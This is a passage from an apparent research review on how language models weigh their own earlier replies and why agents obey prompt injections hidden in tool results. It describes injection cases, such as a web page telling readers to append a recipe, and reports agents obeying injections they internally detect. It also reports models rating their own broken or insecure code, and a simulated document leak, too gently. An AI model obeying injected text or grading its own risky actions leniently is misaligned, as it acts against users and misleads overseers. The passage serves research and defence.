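None of this shows that models are more vulnerable to their own words than to another's. Li and colleagues compared the models' replies with empty ones, which tests whether the content matters. To test whether authorship matters, they would have to replace each harmful reply with another model's reply that contains the same mistake.

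Correcting a model may not be enough to undo the harm from its earlier mistakes. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) tested models that answer questions about videos and had the user contradict their wrong answers. This raised InternVL3.5-8B's accuracy by 11.3 percentage points but LLaVA-Video-7B's by only 1.0. Preventing LLaVA-Video-7B from reading its earlier replies raised its accuracy by 22.0 points.

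### Hiding or summarising old replies

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) used 350 real conversations, which are less artificial than tasks cut into pieces. Four models wrote each reply with the full history and with four shorter versions of it, and GPT-5 judged which reply was better.

| What the model could see | Models whose answers were about as good as with the full history |
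|---|---|
| User messages and a one-sentence summary of each reply | 3 of 4 |
| Only the latest exchange | 3 of 4 |
| User messages, with replies hidden | 1 of 4 |
| Only the current message | 0 of 4 |

The summaries and the latest exchange worked well although they used about an eighth of the context. One reason is that 36 per cent of the later user messages were new requests that a model could answer without any history.

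Huang and colleagues also looked for context pollution, in which a model carries an error, an invented fact or a stylistic habit over from an earlier reply to a later one. In one example, a user asked for code that plotted data with one method and later asked to switch to another. The model kept a setting that suited only the old method, which introduced a bug. Claude Haiku 4.5 found pollution in 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2 (14.3 per cent).

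When the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, all 96 cases they rechecked disappeared. They conclude that the content of the replies, not the length of the context, caused the mistakes. That is probably right, but the definition of these cases partly guarantees the result, because a model can't carry over a mistake from a reply that is no longer in its context.

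The earlier replies in the main comparison came from the datasets, where other models had written them, although the paper's title suggests they were the models' own. The pollution count seems to have used the same histories. If so, GPT-5.2 was carrying over mistakes that GPT-4 models had made.

Huang and colleagues also ran a version in which each model saw its own replies. Two of the four models did better with these replies hidden, although they had done better with the datasets' replies visible. This comes closest to a test of authorship, and it suggests that a model's own replies do more harm than another model's. But the two models were small, and their replies were probably worse than the GPT-4 replies in the datasets. A fair test would need replies of equal quality with the same mistakes.

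Summaries can also preserve a mistake. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) tested several remedies on 107 database tasks that the user revealed in pieces. With the full history, the model solved 56.1 per cent of them. Hiding its replies raised this to 69.2 per cent, but faithful summaries lowered it to between 47.7 and 53.3 per cent. None of the 340 summaries that the researchers checked mentioned an error by the assistant. Summaries may do better in ordinary chat because they mostly remove clutter there. In these database tasks, the main problem was an early misreading, which a faithful summary keeps.

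The best remedy, at 75.7 per cent, was to have a separate model work out what the user wanted from the user's messages alone and then rebuild the context around that. When this second model could also read the assistant's replies, accuracy on a set of hard maths problems fell from 80 to 40 per cent, below the 60 per cent reached with no intervention. Telling it to ignore the replies didn't solve the problem.

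The second model read the replies as a reviewer, not as the speaker, so bad text can mislead a model even when it isn't presented as the model's own. But the assistant and the reviewer were both GPT-5-mini, and a model may be more easily misled by text in its own style. Repeating the test with a reviewer from another company would show whether the shared style matters.

### When an agent needs its own output

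Hiding old replies fails when the user refers to them. A user who writes "the second one is not working" means something that appears only in the assistant's reply. Hiding replies fails completely when an agent uses tools and the harness deletes the tool results too. *Agentic Context Management* reports that on simulated customer service calls, success rates fell from 68–79 per cent to zero for all three models in the main comparison. The agents repeated the same lookups until they ran out of steps.

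An agent may also learn from a mistake it has already fixed. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined pairs of errors in the same run. Agents recovered from 76.0 per cent of later errors when the earlier one was of the same type, compared with 56.8 per cent across all pairs. They completed 60.0 per cent of tasks if they recovered from every error, but only 18.0 per cent if they recovered from some, no better than if they recovered from none (20.6 per cent). Some kinds of error are easier to fix than others, so the higher recovery rate for errors of the same type doesn't prove that the first recovery helped with the second. Researchers could test this by deleting the record of the first recovery from half of the runs and checking whether agents then recover from the second error less often.

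A record of a mistake is also evidence about the state of the world. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 take over 319 unfinished planning tasks in which an agent had saved a wrong value. With the history unchanged, the models got 50 per cent of the next few items right. Accuracy fell to 44 per cent when the researchers edited the history to show the agent saving the correct value but left the wrong one in place. It rose to 66 per cent when they kept the mistake in the history and added a message that pointed it out and gave the correct value, compared with 51 per cent when the added message was uninformative.

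A different model had made the mistake in all of these tasks, so the effects don't depend on a model reading its own errors. But the helpful message came from the user, while the false record appeared as the agent's own action. Models may be less likely to revise what they seem to have done themselves, which could explain part of the difference. Pakhomov and colleagues could check this by adding the same correction as an assistant message.

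A harness that tidies up the export agent's history could do similar damage. If it deletes the guess about three tries but leaves 90 seconds in the configuration file, a model that takes over has no sign that the number needs checking.

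## Do models defend what they said before and judge it more gently?

Models often defend what they said before and judge it more gently, although a model that keeps its answer when nobody objects may drop it as soon as somebody disagrees. The evidence comes from experiments that show a model the same answer, error or piece of code more than once and change only its apparent author. Self-preference is a different effect, in which a judge favours its own text over another text. For instance, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that a panel of models ranked their own medical conversations higher than outside judges did, though Opus scored its own more harshly.

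### Keeping an answer and giving it up

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 or 25.3 degrees for Ban Pa Sak. The model then chose again, and was shown either its first answer or "xx" in its place, along with advice supposedly from another model and that model's stated accuracy. The researchers made up the adviser, so they could have it agree, disagree or give no answer, with any stated accuracy from 50 to 100 per cent.

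Gemma 3 12B changed its first answer in 13.1 per cent of trials when it could see that answer and in 32.5 per cent when it couldn't. It never changed a visible answer unless the adviser disagreed. When the adviser gave no answer, the model's confidence in its first answer was on average 21 percentage points too high if the answer was visible, and almost exactly right if it was hidden. Seeing its own choice should have made no difference, because the model had received no new information and could work out the answer again from the question. Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias, after people's tendency to think better of an option because they chose it. They also found it in Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview.

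When the task was to pick the even number out of two, and the researchers replaced the model's first answer with the wrong one, the model changed that answer 74.5 per cent of the time, compared with 8.8 per cent for its real answers. So it was still using the question and not simply copying the earlier answer. But the mistake was obvious, and a model may copy more when the right answer is less clear.

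To test whether authorship mattered, Kumaran and colleagues told the model that the visible answer came from another model of similar size. The bias disappeared. The model changed the answer in 33.2 per cent of trials when it was visible and 31.3 per cent when it was hidden. They conclude that the model sticks only to its own answers. However, they also told the model that the other model's accuracy was unknown, and they never said this about its own answer. Some of the difference may come from that warning. A fairer test would give the same information about accuracy in both cases.

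The same models overreacted to disagreement. Suppose a model is 80 per cent confident in answer b, and an adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time says a. The model's confidence in b should fall to:

0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63

With its first answer hidden, Gemma 3 12B changed its confidence after disagreement by 2.58 times the correct amount on average. In this example, that would lower its confidence to 0.37, and the model would switch to the less likely answer. After agreement, it changed its confidence by only 1.1 times the correct amount. An adviser who is right half the time on a two-way question is no better than chance, and the prompt stated that 50 per cent was random chance. The model still switched more often than not when such an adviser disagreed, unless its initial confidence was above about 77 per cent.

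GPT-4o is the clearest example of how the two tendencies can coexist. When the adviser gave no answer, the model changed a visible answer 0.7 per cent of the time and a hidden one 35.2 per cent of the time. When the adviser disagreed, the model changed visible answers 83.8 per cent of the time, almost as often as hidden ones. The export agent might similarly keep its "three" for a hundred steps, then give it up when the user writes "I think it's five", without checking the library's documentation at either point.

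### Errors that a model corrects only in other people's text

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own answer. In one example, the question is what 1 + 1 equals, and the next sentence gives the answer as 3. If that sentence belongs to the user, the model corrects it. If it belongs to the model's own answer, the model ends its turn and leaves the error in place. Tsui calls this the self-correction blind spot and measures it as:

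blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after the error in its own answer / accuracy after the error in the user's message)

For example, a model that reaches the right answer 60 per cent of the time after the user's error, and 21 per cent after its own, has a blind spot of 1 − 0.21/0.60, or 65 per cent. The average blind spot was 64.5 per cent across 14 open models that don't reason before answering, and 41.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.

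The two conditions differ in more than whose error it is. In one, the model continues an unfinished answer, while in the other it begins a new reply, where correcting the user is normal. Tsui acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences, and so makes claims about conversational role but not authorship.

The 64.5 per cent figure also comes from planted errors, so it does not estimate how often models miss mistakes they could have caught. When Tsui put models' own errors into a user message, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of them. They may not have known enough to catch the rest.

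Tsui attributes this to most models having seen few examples of an author correcting a mistake mid-answer. In five ordinary fine-tuning datasets, the median example contained no correction words such as "Wait", "However" or "Hold on". In two datasets written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. When Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning examples, its blind spot shrank by 76.0 per cent. The model got better at correcting mathematical errors even though more than 98 per cent of those examples were not about mathematics. It had therefore probably learned a general habit of correcting itself.

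Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent on average without any training, so the models already had much of the knowledge they needed. "But" and "However" also helped, though less.

Tsui also found that a pattern in two small models' activations depended on whether an error was in the user's message or the model's answer. Shifting the activations towards the user-error side made the models correct more of their own errors. With a very strong shift, Llama occasionally wrote the marker that opens an assistant turn before correcting itself, as if it were replying to someone else. "Wait" hardly moved the activations along this pattern, so it must work in another way. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) proposes a mathematical explanation based on how errors spread through a model's attention layers rather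 than on the model's training data.

Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and some corrected their own errors slightly more often than the user's. Today's agents usually reason before they respond, so the problem is probably smaller for them than the average for Tsui's 14 models suggests.

### Moving a claim out of the model's reasoning

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) avoided the main weakness of Tsui's comparison by having the model begin a new reply in every condition. They planted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in the model's reasoning and later asked it to check that reasoning. In some conditions they first repeated the claim word for word in a user message, a tool result or a system message labelled as memory.

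They tested 12 combinations of model and task. In ten, at least one of these labels significantly increased how often the model explicitly rejected the claim, with the largest increase in each ranging from 23 to 93 percentage points. On maths problems, Llama-3.3-70B never rejected wrong claims that appeared only in its reasoning, but it rejected them 86.7 per cent of the time when they also appeared as memory.

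Repeating the claim inside the reasoning had no significant effect, so repetition alone doesn't explain this. Setting the copy apart visually helped. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 16.7 per cent of the claims in its reasoning, 33 to 40 per cent when brackets, a "NOTE" or a meaningless tag marked the copy, and 70 per cent when the copy appeared as memory. Chen and colleagues think models have had little practice in picking out and rejecting parts of their own reasoning, but often respond to claims in other people's messages.

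A model that doesn't reject a claim hasn't necessarily accepted it. Many models silently worked out the right answer, and relabelling the claim made no significant difference to their final answers. But on problems that Qwen2.5-72B had already solved, a wrong claim in its reasoning led it to answer wrongly about 83 per cent of the time, compared with at most 3.3 per cent when the claim came under another label. These figures come from only 30 problems per condition. Adding just one sentence that told the model to treat the memory as true raised the error rate from 3.3 to 70 per cent.

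### Rating one's own code

Developers often ask an agent to check its own work before they accept it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on such checks. A model rated an action or a piece of code either in a fresh context, as part of a user message, or in the conversation where it appeared as the model's own output. Self-attribution bias is the tendency to rate the same work as safer or more correct when it appears as the model's own output.

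One experiment used patches (proposed code changes) for real software bugs, and the project's tests showed which patches worked. The researchers used AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from broken ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

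GPT-5 scored 0.99 when it rated its own patches in a fresh context, which means it put about 1 per cent of pairs in the wrong order. Its score fell to 0.92 (about 8 per cent in the wrong order) when it rated a patch in the turn after writing it, and to 0.89 (about 11 per cent) when it wrote and rated the patch in the same turn. The scores fell mostly because it gave broken patches higher ratings.

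The bias could also affect decisions about safety. In one setting, a model wrote insecure code after following comments planted in the project, and the bias made it five times as likely to approve that code. After Claude Opus 4 leaked a confidential document in a simulated company, it sometimes rated the leak's risk 0 out of 10, but it rated the same action 9 or 10 in a fresh context. Large shifts in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

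Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference. In a fresh context, average ratings typically stayed within half a point out of ten whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author. Placing the code in an assistant turn had a much larger effect, but often only when the model really had written it. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.99 on GPT-5's patches even when they appeared as Claude's own output.

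A model's own text therefore seems to strengthen the effect of the assistant turn. The reason may be the same familiarity that makes models more certain when they read their own text, though Khullar and colleagues didn't test this. The pattern also doesn't hold in every experiment. In simulated computer tasks, placing actions in an assistant turn changed the risk ratings even though none of the models had chosen those actions. When the models rated essays they hadn't written, seven of the ten were on average harsher on essays that appeared to be theirs.

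A developer who tests a self-checking agent on ready-made examples could easily miss its bias toward its own work, because the agent didn't write the examples. More reasoning may not reduce this bias, since giving Claude Sonnet 4 a larger reasoning budget had no consistent effect on how gently it rated its own code.

### When a statement is enough

Khullar and colleagues' finding about stated authorship doesn't hold for every kind of judgement. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, gave eight models moral dilemmas and recorded which of seven positions each model favoured. They then presented the dilemma again and told the model that a different position was the previous answer of the model itself, the user or another AI. In the three older models, this false history had a large effect:

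| Model | Adopted as its own answer | Adopted as the user's | Adopted as another AI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% |
| Qwen-2.5 (7B) | 100% | 100% | 61% |

All five newer models also adopted the position more often when it was supposedly their own than when it was another AI's, but the difference was only 5 to 27 percentage points. It was smallest in GPT-5.4.

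Much of the effect depended on the word "your". GPT-4o adopted the position in 80.6 per cent of trials when the prompt began "Note that your previous answer was", but in only 13.3 per cent without "your" and 24.2 per cent with "your" but without "Note that". For Qwen-3.7-Max, "your" was enough by itself.

A statement may matter more here partly because a model can't run a test to settle a moral dilemma. It can inspect a patch for bugs whoever wrote it, but if it finds two positions equally defensible, it can reasonably use a record of its earlier view to choose between them. That reason is weaker when the model had clearly favoured something else, as some of these models had.

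Wang and Koch also tested whether the models would return to their original view after seeing an argument for it. In trials where the models had adopted the false position, seven of the eight kept it 26 to 47 per cent of the time, and Qwen-2.5 kept it 86 per cent. It no longer mattered who the position had been attributed to. An attacker who can insert a false "previous answer" might therefore change some models' judgements in a way that a single counterargument doesn't undo.

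### From one answer to the next

A model's earlier answer can also affect its answer to a different question. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, asked 22 open models pairs of yes-or-no questions about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding. Each conversation had two versions. The first answer, in the model's own turn, was "Yes" in one and "No" in the other, and everything else before the second answer was the same.

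Armstrong calls the resulting change in the second answer the coupling:

κ = ℓ(second answer | first answer Yes) − ℓ(second answer | first answer No)

Here ℓ is the log-odds of "Yes", ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the model's probability of "Yes" and 1 − p is its probability of "No". If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.7 after a first "Yes" and 0.5 after a first "No", the coupling is 0.85 − 0 = 0.85. A negative coupling means the first "Yes" made a second one less likely.

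To find the cause, Armstrong subtracted the model's activations at "No" from those at "Yes" for each question. The difference is that question's commitment direction, and averaging over many questions gave one shared direction for each model. Armstrong then held the activations constant along the shared direction in a band of layers. This left at most 17 per cent of the coupling in any of the 22 models, while holding them constant along a random direction left at least 75 per cent in every model where Armstrong tried it.

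This is strong evidence that the coupling depends on one pattern of activity, but "commitment" may be too specific a name for it. In two Qwen3 models, the version of the intervention that least damaged ordinary text prediction reversed 34 and 40 per cent of answers to single questions, where the models had no earlier answer to commit to. So the pattern partly reflects a general leaning towards yes or no. Armstrong also always put the first answer in the model's own turn, and so did not test whether the same "Yes" from another participant would produce the same coupling. If it did, the effect would not be commitment to one's own words.

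The coupling was also often negative, whereas a simple drive to repeat oneself would make it positive. In 15 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, fewer than half of the pairs had a positive coupling. Some negative couplings make sense, because someone who considers chess a sport has a reason to deny that it is mainly a hobby. But one version of Qwen3-4B had a positive coupling for 12 per cent of pairs when it answered as a survey respondent and 81 per cent when it answered as an assistant. The questions were the same, so their logic can't explain the change.

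### Is it sycophancy towards oneself?

Sycophancy in language models usually means agreeing with users or flattering them. Khullar and colleagues use "self-sycophancy" for models favouring their own work. The term fairly describes GPT-5's ratings, but it is less helpful as an explanation because it suggests that models side with themselves in general. However, GPT-4o abandoned most of its answers when a fictional adviser disagreed, and several models were harsher on essays that appeared to be theirs.

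A drive for consistency, the explanation Kumaran and colleagues favour, fits the choice-supportive bias better. Consistency makes sense in some tasks, such as Shkolnikov's guessing game, where a model that has revealed its secret choice ought to keep to it. But a drive for consistency explains less well why one system prompt can turn most of Armstrong's couplings from negative to positive.

Training data is the best-supported explanation for the self-correction blind spot, because training on corrections shrank it. Training data may not explain self-attribution bias, though. Reasoning models had almost no blind spot in Tsui's tests, but GPT-5 and other reasoning models still rated their own work too gently. This suggests that failing to correct a wrong answer while writing it is probably a different problem from overrating it afterward.

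Models may also have good reason to trust their earlier work, but that doesn't explain why GPT-5 raised its ratings mainly for broken patches. By the time a model rates a patch, the harness may have removed the reasoning behind it, and the model could sensibly assume that it had thought the patch through. That would justify raising the ratings of all its patches, which would leave their order the same. AUROC depends only on the order, so it should hardly fall unless many ratings reach the top of the scale.

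Researchers could test for rational trust more directly by telling a model how often its own earlier answers and another model's answers had been right. If both had been right 60 per cent of the time, a model that was weighing evidence would keep its own answers as often as the other model's. If it still kept its own more often, the difference would be a bias.

### Reviewing in a fresh session

If the conversation makes a model go easy on its work, the obvious remedy is to have it review the work in a new conversation. This worked well for GPT-5's patches, where its score of 0.99 came from a fresh context. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested the idea on a harder task. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, and five errors were then planted in each. The same model reviewed them under four conditions.

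Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines the share of reported problems that were real with the share of planted errors that the review found. A perfect review scores 100 per cent.

| Review | F1 |
|---|---|
| Fresh session, finished work only | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 27.1% |
| Fresh session, with the original request | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 21.7% |

The fresh session did significantly better than a second review in the same session, but not significantly better than a single review in that session. The first version of the paper reported an advantage over both. Song later excluded one of the three single-review runs because there was no way to confirm that its records were the model's real output. With that run included, the advantage over a single review would still have been significant.

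Even the remaining advantage is uncertain. The fresh-session reviews were in English and the same-session reviews were in Korean, which may have affected both the model's performance and the scoring, since the scoring software compared the reviews with a list of errors written in Korean. The experiment also left little bias for a fresh session to remove, because the errors were planted after the model had finished writing, and Khullar and colleagues found that models were often no gentler on text they hadn't written. Repeating the comparison with the model's own mistakes would be a better test.

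A fresh session also leaves out evidence a reviewer may need, such as the export agent's note that it hadn't checked the number of tries. A developer could pass such notes to the reviewer, preferably in a user message, because models are more willing to question them there.

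## Why do agents obey instructions hidden in tool results?

Suppose the web page that lists the export library's timeout also contains a sentence asking every reader to end their next message with a pancake recipe. The agent reads the page, changes the time limit and ends its report to the user with the recipe. The sentence on the page is a prompt injection, which is text from an untrusted source that makes a model follow instructions its user never gave. The recipe is harmless, but an agent that reads email and runs commands could obey a harmful instruction for the same reason.

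Agents seem to obey these instructions partly because models judge who is speaking more by how a text sounds than by the tag around it. The pancake sentence is under a tool tag, but it reads like a request from a user. There is also evidence that some models notice an injected instruction and obey it anyway, which needs a different explanation.

### Recognising the source or recognising the attack

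According to Ye and colleagues, a model that resists an injection must rely on either role perception or attack memorisation. With role perception, the agent recognises that a page's request for a pancake recipe came from a tool, so it treats the request as information and doesn't follow it, whatever its wording. With attack memorisation, the agent refuses because the text resembles attacks it saw in training. Such an agent may refuse to send anyone a password file but still supply the recipe, because that request doesn't look like an attack.

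An agent could also resist by checking whether an instruction helps with the user's task, though Ye and colleagues don't count this as a separate route. The same web page might tell readers to restart the export service after changing its time limit. A good agent should consider that advice even though it comes from a stranger, whereas the recipe does nothing for the user. This check works less well when an attacker makes the instruction look relevant.

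### Identical text under five tags

To test whether models perceive roles correctly, Ye and colleagues trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a property from a model's activations. Ordinary conversations are poor training data for these probes because the style of the text nearly always matches its tag. A probe trained on them could score well at identifying user text by recognising questions, without learning anything about tags.

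They avoided this by taking 250 passages of non-conversational web text and wrapping each one in five different tags, for system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool text. The five copies had the same words, so the probe couldn't tell them apart by style. The researchers also left out the activations for the tags themselves and added random filler where necessary so that the probe couldn't rely on a passage's position. The probe could succeed only by learning how a tag changes the model's activations for the words inside it.

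For each token, the probe combines the activations h with a set of learned weights w and a constant b for each role, then converts the results into probabilities:

P(user | h) = exp(w_user · h + b_user) / Σ exp(w_r · h + b_r)

The sum runs over all roles r. Ye and colleagues call this probability the token's Userness and define Assistantness, Toolness and Systemness the same way.

They then tried the probes on real conversations. In a chat about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the user's messages averaged 74 per cent Userness and the model's answers 96 per cent Assistantness. After they removed every tag, the averages were 75 and 92 per cent. The probes had learned only how tags affect activations, yet they could identify the speakers without any tags. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model represents "tagged as a user" and "sounds like a user" in much the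 same way.

In an injection, the two conflict. To imitate this, the researchers took 200 conversations, had each model write the assistant's answers itself, and wrapped everything in tool tags.

| Model | Userness of user messages, correct tags | Userness of user messages, tool tags | Assistantness of the model's answers, tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 85.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 93.4% |
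| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 90.4% |

User-style text inside tool tags still registered as user text at 76 to 88 per cent, only 3 to 12 percentage points lower than with the correct tags. The last two columns would be close to zero if tags determined what registered as user text.

The last column matters when an agent reads its own words in a tool result, as when the export agent prints a guess with a command and then reads the output. If the guess still registers as the agent's own despite the tool tag, the agent may be less likely to mistake it for independent confirmation.

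### From confusion to obedience

To test whether role confusion affects what agents do, Ye and colleagues put one fixed command into web pages that gpt-oss-20b had to summarise and varied only the text around it. Across 1,000 attempts, they measured the Userness of the command alone. The attack succeeded in 2 per cent of attempts in the group with the lowest Userness and 70 per cent in the group with the highest.

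Some kinds of surrounding text might make attacks more effective whatever their Userness, so Ye and colleagues controlled for this in a regression. Each rise of 10 percentage points in Userness still multiplied the odds of a successful attack by about 1.8. They also found that when outside text resembles a model's reasoning, the model can trust it as it would its own.

These results show that Userness predicts obedience, but they don't fully prove that Userness causes it. A change in the surrounding text might make a command both more user-like and more persuasive, without one effect depending on the other. G. and Lindsey dealt with a similar problem in their study of surprise by shifting a model's activations while leaving the text unchanged. Doing the same for Userness would be a stronger test. If role confusion causes obedience, raising Userness this way should make a model follow commands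 it would otherwise ignore.

The evidence also comes from a narrow range of models. Ye and colleagues probed four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters and linked Userness to injected commands only in the smallest. Frontier models are probably larger, and their developers have trained them heavily against injections.

A linear probe can also miss information. It uses only the few directions in activation space that best separated the tags on plain web text, and a strong style can shift activations a long way in those directions. The model might still represent the tag accurately elsewhere. Researchers could test this by training a second probe on text in which every style appears under every tag. If that probe predicted the tag reliably, the model would have the right information, and researchers would need to explain why it doesn't use it.

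Tags clearly have some influence. When Chen and colleagues copied a false claim from a model's reasoning into a message with another label, the model often became more willing to reject it. Wrapping a whole conversation in tool tags is also an extreme case, because the exchange between two speakers gives other clues about who is speaking. The models' perception was much more mixed in 100 attacks through web pages, where the injected commands averaged 51 per cent Userness and 33 per cent Toolness.

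Text's position in the context can override its tag, as style can. In gpt-oss-20b, text near the start of the context registered as system text with or without a system tag, while a properly tagged system prompt 100 tokens in scored only about 5 per cent Systemness. Ye and colleagues used the ratio of Systemness to Userness to predict which instruction the model would follow when its system prompt and user disagreed. Across 160 such conflicts, the prediction reached an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for text length and 0.5 for guessing. Perceived role therefore explains some of the model's choice, but much remains unexplained.

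### Noticing an injection and obeying anyway

A model might correctly perceive the source of an instruction but give that source too much authority, as a person might follow instructions in a letter they know came from a stranger. Experiments that only observe behaviour can't rule this out. Earlier studies found that moving an instruction from one role to another often leaves a model's output unchanged, which could mean either that the model misperceives the role or that it perceives the role and disregards it.

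Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for the second possibility in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks in which some tool results contain injected instructions. Just before each of the agent's turns, they applied a linear probe to the model's activations to predict whether the latest tool result contained an injected instruction.

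The probes worked well on all eight open models, which ranged in size from 2 billion parameters to 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3). The best probe for each model had an AUROC between 0.934 and 0.979 on tasks, attacks and system prompts absent from the probes' training data. Dong and colleagues then had another model rewrite injections until they succeeded. The probes still scored 0.999 on Qwen3-8B and 0.992 on Gemma 4 31B, so the injection was clearly detectable from the models' internal states even when they obeyed it.

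The models' written reasoning shows a similar gap. Dong and colleagues examined 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B had read an injection and the probe had flagged it. In 47.0 per cent of them, the model recognised the risk in its reasoning but took no defensive action. In another 30.9 per cent, it never discussed the risk. Role confusion does not explain the first group well, because a model that thought the command came from its user would have less reason to call it a risk.

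Qwen3-8B resisted injected instructions much better when it was warned about them. On a difficult set of tasks, 47.2 per cent of attacks succeeded without a warning. That fell to 2.9 per cent when the researchers prefilled the model's reasoning with a short warning about injections each time the probe raised an alarm. The model could evidently identify the instruction as one it shouldn't follow, but it often failed to do so unprompted.

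A model might detect an injection without identifying its source, however. Dong and colleagues compared tool results with and without an injected command, so their probe might respond to any command addressed to the model, or to wording typical of attacks. They could test this by putting the same commands in user messages. If the probe flagged those too, that would suggest it was not tracking the source. Ye and colleagues instead kept the text the same and changed its tag. Both findings could therefore be true of one model, which might register that a tool result contains something suspicious and still represent the command as user text.

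In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) compared several such signals on two newer open models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma 4 26B. They gave each model 2,000 injections, sorted the injections by whether the model obeyed, and measured how well each signal separated each group from 1,000 harmless inputs. PIShield is a probe trained to detect whether an injection is present, and Attention Tracker measures how far a model's attention moves away from the user's instruction.

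| Signal | Qwen3.6: obeyed | Qwen3.6: resisted | Gemma 4: obeyed | Gemma 4: resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Dong and colleagues' probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |

PIShield was better at picking out the attacks that failed, which makes sense if models tend to resist the injections they recognise most clearly. The role probe was better at picking out the attacks that succeeded, as role confusion predicts. Gupta and Tembey also cite a study by Qin and others in which a detector identified injections perfectly but predicted which of them would succeed with an AUROC of only 0.707.

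This is useful but indirect support from outside Ye and colleagues' team. Gupta and Tembey measured Systemness, not Userness, and the successful attacks may have differed from the others in wording or length. Attention Tracker's high scores are also less informative than they look, because a model has to draw on an instruction to carry it out. Heavy attention to the injected text may therefore be part of obeying it rather than the reason for it.

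A more direct test would be to stop an agent just before it acts and ask who gave the instruction. If the cause is role confusion, agents about to obey should name the user more often than agents about to refuse. If the cause is bad ranking, agents should correctly name the web page and still obey. Researchers would have to ask the question in a separate copy of the run, because asking it could make the agent more wary.

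### Success rates in late 2026

Frontier models now resist most injections in their developers' tests. OpenAI distinguishes direct injections, in which a user tries to override higher-priority instructions, from indirect ones, which arrive through a tool. In August 2026 it reported that about 0.05 per cent of direct attacks and 3.77 per cent of indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. In October it reported that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99 per cent of direct and 97.13 per cent of indirect attacks, according to Cross (2026), *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. The success rate for indirect attacks was therefore 2.87 per cent, which would be a reduction of about a quarter in two months if the tests were the same.

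Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, as its most robust model on an external benchmark of indirect injection. Anthropic reported that its predecessor, Mythos 5, had the best result yet on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, but scored between two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, on coding and computer-use tests. Digital Applied (2026) reports that in an adaptive coding test, 0.41 per cent of attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5, which shares Mythos 5's weights, and 2.09 per cent against Opus 4.8.

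Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* gives a less favourable reading of the same results. It describes Mythos 5 and its safeguards as less effective at blocking injections, and criticises Anthropic for reporting this quietly beneath a reassuring headline. The two readings are compatible if Simula was comparing Mythos 5 with Mythos Preview, since the coding figures show an improvement only over Opus 4.8.

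The success rate of these attacks also depends heavily on the agent's task and how many times the attacker can try. In February, VentureBeat reported Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and the chance of a success by the 200th attempt was 78.6 per cent. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1 per cent.

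If those attempts had been independent, the chance of at least one success would have reached 86 per cent after only ten:

1 − (1 − 0.178)¹⁰ ≈ 0.86

Even a low success rate gives little protection if an attacker can keep trying. At 2.87 per cent per attempt, an attacker whose attempts were independent would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 24 attempts. The actual figure was below 50 per cent even after 200 attempts, so some of the test scenarios must have resisted nearly every attempt while others failed quickly. An average can therefore hide a few situations in which an attack almost always works.

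Attacks also still succeed in independent tests. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark built on long business tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, reports successful attacks on frontier models from every provider it covers, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor is a security company with a commercial interest in finding such weaknesses, but that doesn't make the weaknesses it finds less real. None of these percentages measures how often real users are harmed, which also depends on how many attackers there are and what each agent can do.

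### Why fixed tests and adaptive testers disagree

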